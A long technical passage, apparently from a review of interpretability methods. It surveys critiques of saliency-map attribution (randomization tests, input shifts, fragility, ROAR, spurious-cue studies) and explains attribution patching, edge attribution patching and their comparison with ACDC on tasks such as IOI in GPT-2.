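Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs to the test. Their smoothed version averages every method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. The gradient methods' similarity scores rose strongly, as expected if noise in their maps had helped them in the original test, while guided backpropagation's scores hardly changed.

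The repair had less effect on the largest SSIM gap between any two of the seven methods, which fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Roughly nine tenths of the gap remained, so a defender of the 2018 results can argue that noise accounts for only a small part of the differences between methods.

The other repair drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the values of a map into 100 bins, lets pᵢ be the share of values in bin i, and computes the entropy ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The score is the relative increase in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

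(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

An entropy increase from 2 to 3 gives a score of 0.5. The reasoning is that a random network has less to explain, so its map should be less orderly. Guided backpropagation scored higher than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. But the entropy test has an invariance too, because a histogram records how many pixels have each value but not where they are. If randomization moved all the attribution from a cat to a dog without changing the values, the score would be zero.

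As a control, Hedström and colleagues included a "method" that returns random numbers and should rank last. The entropy test ranked it lower than the original test did, but in some settings the random control still scored slightly better than Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or an LRP rule. They also rated each test's reliability from 0 to 1, based on whether its results stay stable under minor disturbances and change under severe ones. In all 16 combinations of dataset, network and methods, at least one repaired test was rated higher than the original, though often by less than the variation between runs. The highest rating for any test was 0.74.

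### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Two constructed cases show how far the test's verdicts can be trusted. In the first, the correct map really is the edges. Take a model that adds up the changes in brightness along a strip of pixels:

f(x) = w · Σᵢ |xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ|, with w > 0

For the strip 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, the gradient is (0, 0, −w, w, 0, 0) if we take the slope of |z| at zero to be zero, as common software does. A trained weight of 2 and a random weight of 0.5 give maps that are identical after rescaling, so the plain gradient fails the test. But both maps are correct, because the model responds only to edges whatever w is. The gradient does depend on what the model computes, and a model that responded to something else would get a different map. The failure shows only that nobody could use this rescaled map to tell the trained model from the random one.

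A useless method can also pass. Suppose a program converts the network's weights into a seed for a random number generator and returns the resulting noise as its map. The map contains no information about the image or the prediction. But changing a single weight changes the whole map, so the similarity after randomizing the weights, or after retraining on shuffled labels, is about zero, which is as good a result as any method can get. The program also passes the smoothed test, because averaging over copies of the image does nothing to noise that doesn't depend on the image. It fails the entropy test, because the noise is equally disordered before and after.

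Passing the test is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is good. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. But as the edge example shows, the map has to change only if the correct explanation changes. The original paper makes a similar qualification about invariances.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization affects the map, not to rank methods. Used this way, the test excludes very little, since Hedström and colleagues found that the maps of every method they tried, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree.

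The case against guided backpropagation as an explanation of the chosen class still holds because it also rests on the class-switching results of Nie and colleagues, which required no randomization. The plain gradient passed the randomization test, but this shows only that the gradient depends on the weights, which is clear from its definition, and noise may have improved its score. The test does not measure how accurately a gradient predicts the effect of removing or replacing part of a network. Measuring that requires interventions on the trained network.

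## Why attribution lost trust, and who kept using it

The randomization tests were one of several findings that damaged the credibility of saliency maps between 2017 and 2022. The critics had the same problem as the methods' inventors, because nobody knows the correct map for a natural photograph. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) note in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that knowing it would require a full account of how the network reaches its decision, which is what the map is supposed to supply. Most of the critical studies therefore made changes whose effect on a correct map seemed predictable.

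### A change of encoding

Kindermans and colleagues compared two networks that classified the same MNIST digits, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other using values from −1 to 0. The networks differed only in the constants that their first layers add. This difference exactly cancelled the shift in pixel values, so both networks gave the same output for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should therefore give the same map for both.

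For the function 3x₁ − 2x₂, subtracting 1 from both inputs moves the point (2, 1) to (1, 0), and adding 1 to the function keeps the output at 4. The gradient is still (3, −2), but gradient × input changes from (6, −2) to (3, 0). On MNIST, likewise, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed the test, while gradient × input failed. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zero but passed with a black image as the baseline, because the value for black shifts with the encoding.

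Attribution with a black baseline also failed under a more elaborate input shift. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint fixed pattern to every image, adjusted the network's biases to cancel it, and obtained a map that showed a hand-drawn cat as the explanation for the network's classification of a digit.

These failures come from the baseline, not the gradient. Zero means black in one encoding and white in the other, so the two maps measure contributions from different starting points. Adding the same faint pattern to the black baseline would remove the cat, but only someone who knew the pattern was there could do this. The correction works because integrated gradients depends on the input only through its path from the baseline. Kindermans and colleagues were most concerned about audio and language models, where a user could not spot such a manipulation by eye.

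Even with an agreed baseline, an attribution with the sum property cannot, by itself, show which way the output will move if the input increases slightly. For example, the functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so any method with the sum property must assign 1 to the input in both cases. But a small increase from x = 1 raises f and lowers g, whose slope there is −1.

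### Fragility

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and changed the photographs by amounts too small to see. They took 512 ImageNet pictures that SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, labelled correctly, and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 brightness levels. The labels did not change. On average, less than 30 percent of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important stayed in the top 1,000, whether the map came from the plain gradient, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, although the overall shape of the maps changed little.

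Ghorbani and colleagues could move the whole highlighted region with deliberate changes of the same size. They adjusted the picture in up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most altered the map, and kept only results that the network still gave the original label. In one example, the highlighted region moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

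A small change to the input can change the gradient map because of the network's curvature. When an input changes by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a linear function H is zero, so the map cannot change. The function max(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is at the opposite extreme. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (1.01, 1) and (0, 1) at (1, 1.01). The output is 1.01 at both points, but the entire attribution has moved to the other input. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline moves the same way, from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01).

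Both gradients in this example are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues say the same of the maps for their photographs, that each correctly shows the network's sensitivity at its own input and that the network itself is fragile. That does not help a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy, one of the uses they had in mind.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct check is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this can mislead. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Much of the information was therefore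 still there, and most of the original fall came from the pictures being unlike those the first network was trained on.

Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses the method being tested to rank the pixels of every training and test image, then replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour. It trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A good ranking should put the pixels the new network needs first, so lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and used three datasets. The table gives the ImageNet results with 90 percent of the pixels removed.

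| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 |

The three basic methods did worse than chance, and ordinary SmoothGrad did not improve on them. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad also use noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Both did far better than any other ranking.

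Part of the poor result comes from the treatment of signs. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, so pixels that counted strongly against the class were among the last removed. When they squared the values first, which gives the same order as absolute values, all three basic methods did slightly better than random, still a weak result for methods with full access to the network. Simonyan and colleagues had used absolute values in their original gradient maps, so the worse-than-random result does not apply to the method as they proposed it.

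The shape of the deleted region also affects the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tried two kinds of random deletion on photographs of 200 bird species. The retrained network was 71 percent accurate when they deleted half of the pixels at random, but only 28 percent accurate when they deleted a randomly placed rectangle of the same area. Neither deletion uses any information about a network. The gap probably arises because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can make up for scattered losses more easily than for a missing block.

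Blurring a map makes its top-ranked pixels clump together. It cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where Grad-CAM's smooth maps did well and another method's maps did as well after smoothing. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so clumping may explain some of these two methods' success.

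Song and colleagues also construct a case in which ROAR gives a perfect score to a map that contains no information about the network it is supposed to explain. The correct label is the first of two random bits. One network's map marks the first bit, and another's marks the second. Replacing both with a fixed map that always marks the first bit produces the perfect score, because a network retrained without that bit can only guess the label. ROAR measures how useful the deleted pixels were to a newly trained network, which may differ from how the original network used them.

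### Cues that nobody suspected

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made up for the missing ground truth by adding a cue to the training images of one class so that the network would learn to rely on it. The cue was a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and the images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs. They counted a network as reliant if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85 percent of them to the cue's class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10 percent.

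When a network relies on the tag, the ideal map for a tagged image marks only the tag. The table shows how similar the actual maps were to that ideal, measured by SSIM. It also shows the similarity for a normal network, which ignores the tag, so its map should not resemble the ideal.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, reliant network | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
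| Hand X-rays, normal network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, reliant network | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they marked it almost as much when the network did not. For the plain gradient on dog photographs, the normal network scored higher than the reliant one. The absolute scores mean little because SSIM counts areas where both maps are blank as identical. The gap between reliant and normal networks is more informative, and it is small, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

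A user who does not suspect a tag may never examine a tagged image. To imitate this, Adebayo and colleagues took images without the cue and compared the maps of networks that relied on it with the maps of normal networks. They concluded that the maps would not alert users, but their results are ambiguous. For the three true gradient methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, mostly in the range they call weak. The maps did differ, although a user with only one network would have no second map for comparison.

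Their experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, gives clearer evidence. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. For a network that relied on spurious cues, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they knew that such cues were possible. The maps made people hesitate but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group with a median of 2 had been warned about spurious cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance.

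Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using attribution to confirm that a model relies on a visible cue the user already suspects. This fits the earlier success with the classifier of doctors and nurses, where the faces and hairstyles were visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect cues the user does not know about.

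### How far the loss of trust went

Doubts about saliency maps soon entered general discussion in machine learning. In February 2019, *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* listed the robustness of saliency maps as a myth, using results from Ghorbani and colleagues. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) described a recurring pattern. Researchers present a method with simple demonstrations, later experiments cast doubt on it, and further evaluations contradict one another until nobody can say which method suits which task. Chaszczewicz found the same pattern in work on attention weights and graph neural networks, which suggests that the problem was not specific to gradients.

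These results undermined the practice of treating a plausible picture as sufficient proof of what a network had learned, but they did not discredit attribution itself. Kindermans and colleagues called saliency methods valuable tools for gaining intuition about a network. Ghorbani and colleagues wrote that they did not consider interpretations meaningless, and Hooker and colleagues presented the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared as important progress. Some of the critics had developed the methods. Been Kim, for example, co-authored SmoothGrad as well as the 2018 randomization tests and the encoding, retraining and planted-cue studies. Adebayo and colleagues went furthest, suggesting in 2022 that detecting unknown cues might need a completely different paradigm.

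Research on the methods also continued. Binder and colleagues were still defending relevance propagation in 2023, and *Hidden Monotonicity* tested a variant of it in 2026. In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had applied attribution to activations inside image networks. Nanda cites it as related work in *Attribution Patching* and names integrated gradients as a favourite among gradient methods. Nanda's technique uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. It began as a project at the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2022, after Chris Olah, a researcher there, suggested looking at gradient approximations. Nanda recommends using it to generate hypotheses and then checking them with more rigorous methods.

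### Attribution over generated text

Other researchers still use attribution for its original purpose, relating an output to its input. This is more complicated in language models because each new token depends on the tokens the model has already generated as well as on the prompt. Common methods add up the prompt's direct influence on the answer but ignore its indirect influence through the text generated in between.

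Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, include that indirect influence with a method called CAGE. An existing attribution method, such as integrated gradients, first scores the influence of all earlier text on each generated piece. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. These scores become the weights of a graph. To find a prompt sentence's total influence on the answer, CAGE multiplies the weights along each path from the sentence to the answer, then adds the products. Suppose an answer draws 0.2 of its weight from prompt sentence A and 0.8 from an intermediate sentence, which itself draws 0.1 from A and 0.9 from prompt sentence B. The total for A is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the total for B is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, whereas counting only direct influence would give B zero.

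Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured how evenly the attribution covered the relevant ones. CAGE improved this score in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method, by 40 percent on average. The gains came mainly from methods that delete or replace text. With integrated gradients, the score rose from 0.551 to 0.635 on one model but fell slightly on two others.

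Walker and Ewetz also deleted the top-ranked sentences and measured how much less likely the original output became. CAGE performed best in every comparison. These tests replaced the sentences with end-of-sequence tokens and did not retrain the model, so Hooker and colleagues' objection about unfamiliar inputs applies. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which is another weakness because discarding negative contributions made many modified backward rules fail the randomization tests. But Walker and Ewetz report that keeping the negative scores made results worse.

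Walker and Ewetz call the structure in CAGE an "attribution graph", but its nodes are pieces of text, whereas the nodes of attribution graphs in circuit tracing are mostly features inside the model. They state that CAGE does not directly interpret the model's internal computation.

### The case for training models to be explained

In August 2026, Guide Labs, a developer of interpretable language models, raised a more fundamental objection in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The paper's last author, Julius Adebayo, had led both the 2018 randomization tests and the planted-cue study. The paper argues that people usually want to know what would happen if they removed something. A gradient predicts this well only if the model is close to linear over the whole change, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that.

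Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, requires the attribution to predict the effect of an intervention within a tolerance ξ:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ is the measured change in the logit and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the attribution implies. For gradient × input on 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the function has levelled off, the error is 1. The second condition, validity, requires the intervention to resemble something the model was trained on. Otherwise the measured effect may only show how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs, as it did when Hooker and colleagues deleted pixels without retraining.

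Their own model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and aims to meet both conditions by design. During training it learns to fill in masked tokens, so a masked token is a familiar way to represent missing text. Just before the output, the model also splits its internal state into contributions from named concepts and a remainder. The logit for a token y is then an exact sum:

ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

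where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the remainder. Removing a concept at this stage changes the logit by exactly φ_c(y). Madsen and colleagues report that the model scores within about 10 percent of the average of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

The exact sum covers only the last step of the computation, not how the earlier layers computed the concepts, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim the whole model is understandable. For input tokens, they define attribution as the measured effect of masking one token at a time. This avoids the error of a linear estimate but has the usual compute demands and limits of one-at-a-time ablation.

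They accept that gradient methods can in principle succeed on ordinary models, but object that success is not guaranteed, because a user may have no way of knowing how linear a given model is. The gradient alone does not reveal this, but a user who can run the model can test a sample of interventions and compare the measured effects with the gradient's predictions.

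## Attribution patching: a gradient estimate of an intervention

Attribution patching uses gradients to predict the result of activation patching, an experiment on a language model. Anyone with access to the model can also run the experiment and compare the prediction with the actual result. Researchers had no such result to compare with the saliency map of a photograph.

### Activation patching on two prompts

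Nanda explains the experiment with two prompts for GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019:

- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to"
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to"

The right next word is "Mary" for the clean prompt and "John" for the corrupted one. Researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI), because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". The metric m is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. The experiment has four steps:

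1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store all its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record m.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as one head's output at one token, with its stored clean value. Everything downstream of it then responds to the new value.
4. Record how far m has moved, and repeat step 3 for every activation of interest.

Much of the model's computation on this sentence does not depend on which name appears twice, such as recognising English text and working out that a name should come next. These computations run much the same way on both prompts, so a patch barely changes them, whereas setting an activation to zero could disrupt them. They also tend to raise both names' logits equally, which cancels in the logit difference. GPT-2 Small's general bias towards "John", the more common word, does not cancel. It adds about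 1 to the "John" logit, when the whole logit difference is only about 3. Nanda removes this bias by averaging over pairs of prompts with the names' roles swapped.

Nanda first patched the whole residual stream, one layer and one position at a time. Patching restored the clean answer only at the name before "gave" in the early layers, and only at the final "to" in the late layers. This shift happens around layers 7 and 8, where attention heads move information about the repeated name to the end of the sentence.

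### Three passes for every patch

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every activation. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 attention heads, or 1,200 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, and patching each MLP neuron the same way would take about 31 million.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with a first-order Taylor estimate. Let a be one activation, usually a vector, and let m(a) be the logit difference on the corrupted prompt when the experimenter sets that activation to a. Near the corrupted value, m is approximately linear:

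m(a_clean) ≈ m(a_corr) + (a_clean − a_corr) · ∂m/∂a

The derivative is the one at a_corr. Moving m(a_corr) to the left gives the estimated effect of the patch:

m(a_clean) − m(a_corr) ≈ (a_clean − a_corr) · ∂m/∂a

The dot denotes the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives every a_clean, and one on the corrupted prompt gives every a_corr. All the patches start from the same corrupted run, so a single backward pass from m gives all the derivatives. Each patch's estimate then takes only a subtraction and a dot product.

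For example, suppose two heads each output a single number, a and b, and m = 3a + b² − 4. On the corrupted prompt, a = 0 and b = 1, so m = −3. On the clean prompt, a = 1 and b = 2, so m = 3.

| | Clean minus corrupted | Derivative on corrupted run | Estimated effect | Effect measured by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The estimate is exact for a because m is linear in a. It is a third too low for b because the slope of b² increases between the corrupted and the clean value.

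Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching for the heads of GPT-2 XL on 100 tokens. Activation patching takes 120,000 forward passes, one for each head at each position. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which equal about 4 forward passes if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. Nanda admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since an experimenter could first patch each head at all positions together and then look more closely at the important ones. But even that first step takes 1,200 forward passes, 300 times as much computation as the gradient estimate.

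The formula closely resembles gradient × input, with the corrupted activation as the baseline and the slope taken at the baseline instead of at the input. Nanda also describes a variant that needs no corrupted prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient on the clean run, which is gradient × activation. Attribution patching also has a precedent in a 2019 score for pruning attention heads. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted that score to use corrupted activations and found that the adapted score equals attribution patching, except that it takes absolute values.

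### First results

Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. The two agreed well for the outputs of attention heads, for the queries and keys that determine a head's attention pattern, and for the values that the head averages. They also agreed for the attention patterns and for the outputs of whole layers, except the first MLP layer. The estimates were poor for that layer and for the residual stream.

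Nanda's explanation is that a linear estimate works best for small changes. Patching a head's output usually changes only a small part of the residual stream, while patching the stream itself replaces everything at that position. In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP layer seems to act largely as an extension of the token embedding, the vector that first represents each token. Tokens are discrete, so there is little reason to expect the model to respond linearly along the line from the embedding of "John" to that of "Mary".

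The evidence was encouraging but limited to scatter plots for one task in one small model. Nanda called the project incomplete and hoped others would look for cases where the method fails. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes attribution patching as finding a circuit in two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda makes the weaker claim that these passes yield a list of candidates, and says the researcher should then actually patch the top ones. When screening this way, missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one, because a single forward pass can expose a false alarm, while a component with a low estimate may never be tested.

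### From activations to edges

A circuit includes the connections between parts, called edges, as well as the parts themselves. Because the residual stream is a running sum, an experimenter can patch a single edge by replacing one earlier head's contribution to the input of one later head, leaving every other part's input alone. At the level of heads and MLP layers, GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges.

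Conmy and colleagues had automated the search for circuits with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that patches edges one at a time, starting at the output and working backwards. It replaces an edge's activation with the corrupted one and measures how much the model's output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. But the search is slow. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured 99 minutes for one run on the IOI task in GPT-2.

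Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effects of all edges at once. They patched from the corrupted prompt into the clean run, so the gradient comes from the clean run. If e is the earlier part's contribution and v is the whole input to the later part, the score of the edge is

|(e_corr − e_clean) · ∂m/∂v|

Because v is a sum of contributions, a small change to any one of them has the same effect as an equal change to v. One gradient per receiving part is therefore enough to score all the edges into it, and a single backward pass computes all these gradients. Edge attribution patching ranks the edges by score and keeps the top k.

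Attribution patching does not work with the KL divergence, the metric that Conmy and colleagues recommended, which measures how far the output probabilities are from those of the intact model. The divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so it starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero and every attribution score would be zero too. Syed and colleagues used task metrics such as the logit difference instead.

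Syed and colleagues tested how well each method recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand. The tasks were IOI, the number task (Greater-Than) and Docstring, in which a four-layer model continues the documentation of a Python function. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 when a method separates the circuit's edges perfectly from the rest and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. Edge attribution patching had the highest AUC on two of the tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the highest on the third. They concluded that their method, edge attribution patching, was better overall, and it was far faster.

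Later comparisons disagree. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports that ACDC often took hours and had no better AUC than the alternatives. Wang and colleagues found ACDC clearly ahead on two tasks. The table gives Wang and colleagues' AUCs alongside those Conmy and colleagues had published for ACDC.

| | ACDC, Conmy and colleagues (KL / task metric) | ACDC, Wang and colleagues (KL / task metric) | Edge attribution patching, Wang and colleagues (task metric) |
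|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.87 / 0.59 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 / 0.46 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Docstring | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.83 |

With the task metric, ACDC's AUC on IOI is 0.59 in one paper and 0.97 in the other. That gap is larger than any Wang and colleagues found between the two methods, so we cannot tell from these scores which is better. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the hand-found circuits used as the standard probably include unnecessary edges and leave out important ones.

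Circuit faithfulness avoids this problem because it measures how much of the behaviour remains when an experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used this measure to compare ACDC with a version of edge attribution patching that uses integrated gradients. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 percent of the full model's accuracy, while attribution patching circuits with the same number of edges kept only 2 to 15 percent. The attribution patching circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to be comparably faithful. One likely reason is that ACDC tests each edge with all the earlier removals in place, while a gradient ranking scores each edge as if it were the only one to change.

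### An estimate that can be wrong

Unlike a saliency map, attribution patching estimates a quantity that is defined without reference to the gradient. Saliency methods defined a pixel's importance in different ways, so when gradient × input and ablation gave a pixel different values, neither was wrong by its own definition. In attribution patching, the researcher chooses a prompt, an activation, a replacement value and a metric, which together define the quantity m(a_clean) − m(a_corr). One forward pass gives its true value, so the estimate's error can be measured. In the earlier example, the estimate of 2 for head b is off by 1.

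The choice of baseline is also easier to justify. A black image is an arbitrary stand-in for missing information, and Kindermans and colleagues showed how much attributions depend on that choice. In attribution patching, the researcher chooses the corrupted prompt to fit the question, here why the model answers "Mary" and not "John". A different corrupted prompt gives different attributions because it corresponds to a different question.

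Syed and colleagues compared the estimated and measured effects of edges on the Docstring task and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). From the slope of the linear fit, 0.531, they concluded that the gradient overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. The outliers they examined were edges from the embeddings, where the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value.

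Even estimates this rough can recover a circuit, as long as they rank most of the important edges near the top. On IOI, only 6 edges outside the hand-found circuit had a score above 0.25 in absolute value. On Docstring, Syed and colleagues used the gradient to discard most edges and then ran ACDC on those that remained, which recovered the circuit better than the gradient alone.

Comparing estimates with measured effects on a sample of patches directly tests the agreement that Madsen and colleagues later required. They also required interventions that are familiar to the model. Patching meets this requirement better than setting activations to zero, because the replacement activations come from a real run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that patching tends to leave the model in a less unusual state. That state is still a mixture of two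 runs, and there may be no single prompt that would produce it.

### Limits of the experiment itself

Even a perfect estimate of a patch's effect has the limits of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate one of them with two components, A and B, that both send signals to a third. The third acts as an AND gate if it needs both signals and as an OR gate if either is enough. If the signals a and b are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the AND gate's output is ab and the OR gate's is a + b − ab. The table shows how patching A alone changes the output.

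| | AND: ab | OR: a + b − ab |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A into the corrupted run | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted A into the clean run | −1 | 0 |

Patching clean activations into the corrupted run finds components that are sufficient to restore the answer, so it misses both inputs of an AND gate. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run finds components that are necessary, so it misses both inputs of an OR gate. The gradient estimate equals the true effect in all four cases, because each function is linear in a when b is fixed. Only patching both inputs at once would reveal how A and B act together.

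Backup heads behave somewhat like an OR gate. In the IOI circuit, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablate one of them, other heads that normally contribute little change their attention patterns and partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so a head that raises the right logit by 2 would appear to contribute only 0.6. Nanda suggests that the gradient's inaccuracy may even help researchers find backup heads. These heads respond in a strongly nonlinear way, so a linear estimate is likely to give them a large value that researchers will notice, although the value may be wrong.

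The metric can also make a patch look more or less effective than it is. Suppose the logit difference is −3 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one. An intervention that sets both logits to zero brings the difference to 0, halfway to its clean value. A patch that recovers half of the difference may therefore have only erased the wrong answer, without restoring the right one. Nanda warns against using the probability of the right word as the metric, because it depends exponentially on the logit. A patch that recovers half of the logit difference can then appear to have little effect.

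The corrupted prompt determines what patching can find. In the clean prompt, the right answer is "Mary", the second name in the sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI sentence, including these three:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The right name and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The right name, but not its position |
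| John and Mary … Alice | No name appears twice, so the task breaks down |

A head that tracks only the position of the right name will show no effect with the prompt in the middle row, even if the model relies on that head. Heads that detect English text or the need for a name will show little effect with any of the three prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming a circuit. To confirm it, the researcher corrupts everything outside the circuit at once and checks that the model still shows the behaviour.

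Even a confirmed circuit describes the model only on the kind of prompt the researcher used. In the model from the Docstring task, one attention head continues repeated text in one part of the circuit and attends to the previous token in another. Nanda points out that on a narrower set of prompts, the same head could easily have appeared to do only one of these jobs.

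## Errors of the gradient estimate and their corrections

Suppose a unit applies the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its input z is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the corrupted input into the clean run changes the unit's output from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of −0.498. Attribution patching multiplies the change in input, −6, by the slope at the clean value, about 0.0025, and predicts −0.015. This estimate misses 97 percent of the effect because the sigmoid is almost flat at 6. Using the slope at the corrupted value instead gives −1.5, three times the actual change.

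The slopes along the path from 6 to 0 give a much better estimate. The table divides the path into five equal parts and lists the slope at the midpoint of each.

| Input z | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the sigmoid | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.122 | 0.229 |

The average slope is 0.083, and −6 × 0.083 = −0.498, which matches the true change to three decimals. This is the integrated gradients calculation with the corrupted value as the baseline, except that the sign is reversed because the patch moves from the clean value to the baseline.

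### Axioms, path and baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued for integrated gradients in 2017 by listing properties that any attribution method should have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one number and the outputs differ, that number gets a nonzero attribution. A number that the function ignores gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their layers are arranged.
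- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Completeness, here called the sum property.
- Symmetry: two inputs that play interchangeable roles in the function, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal attributions.

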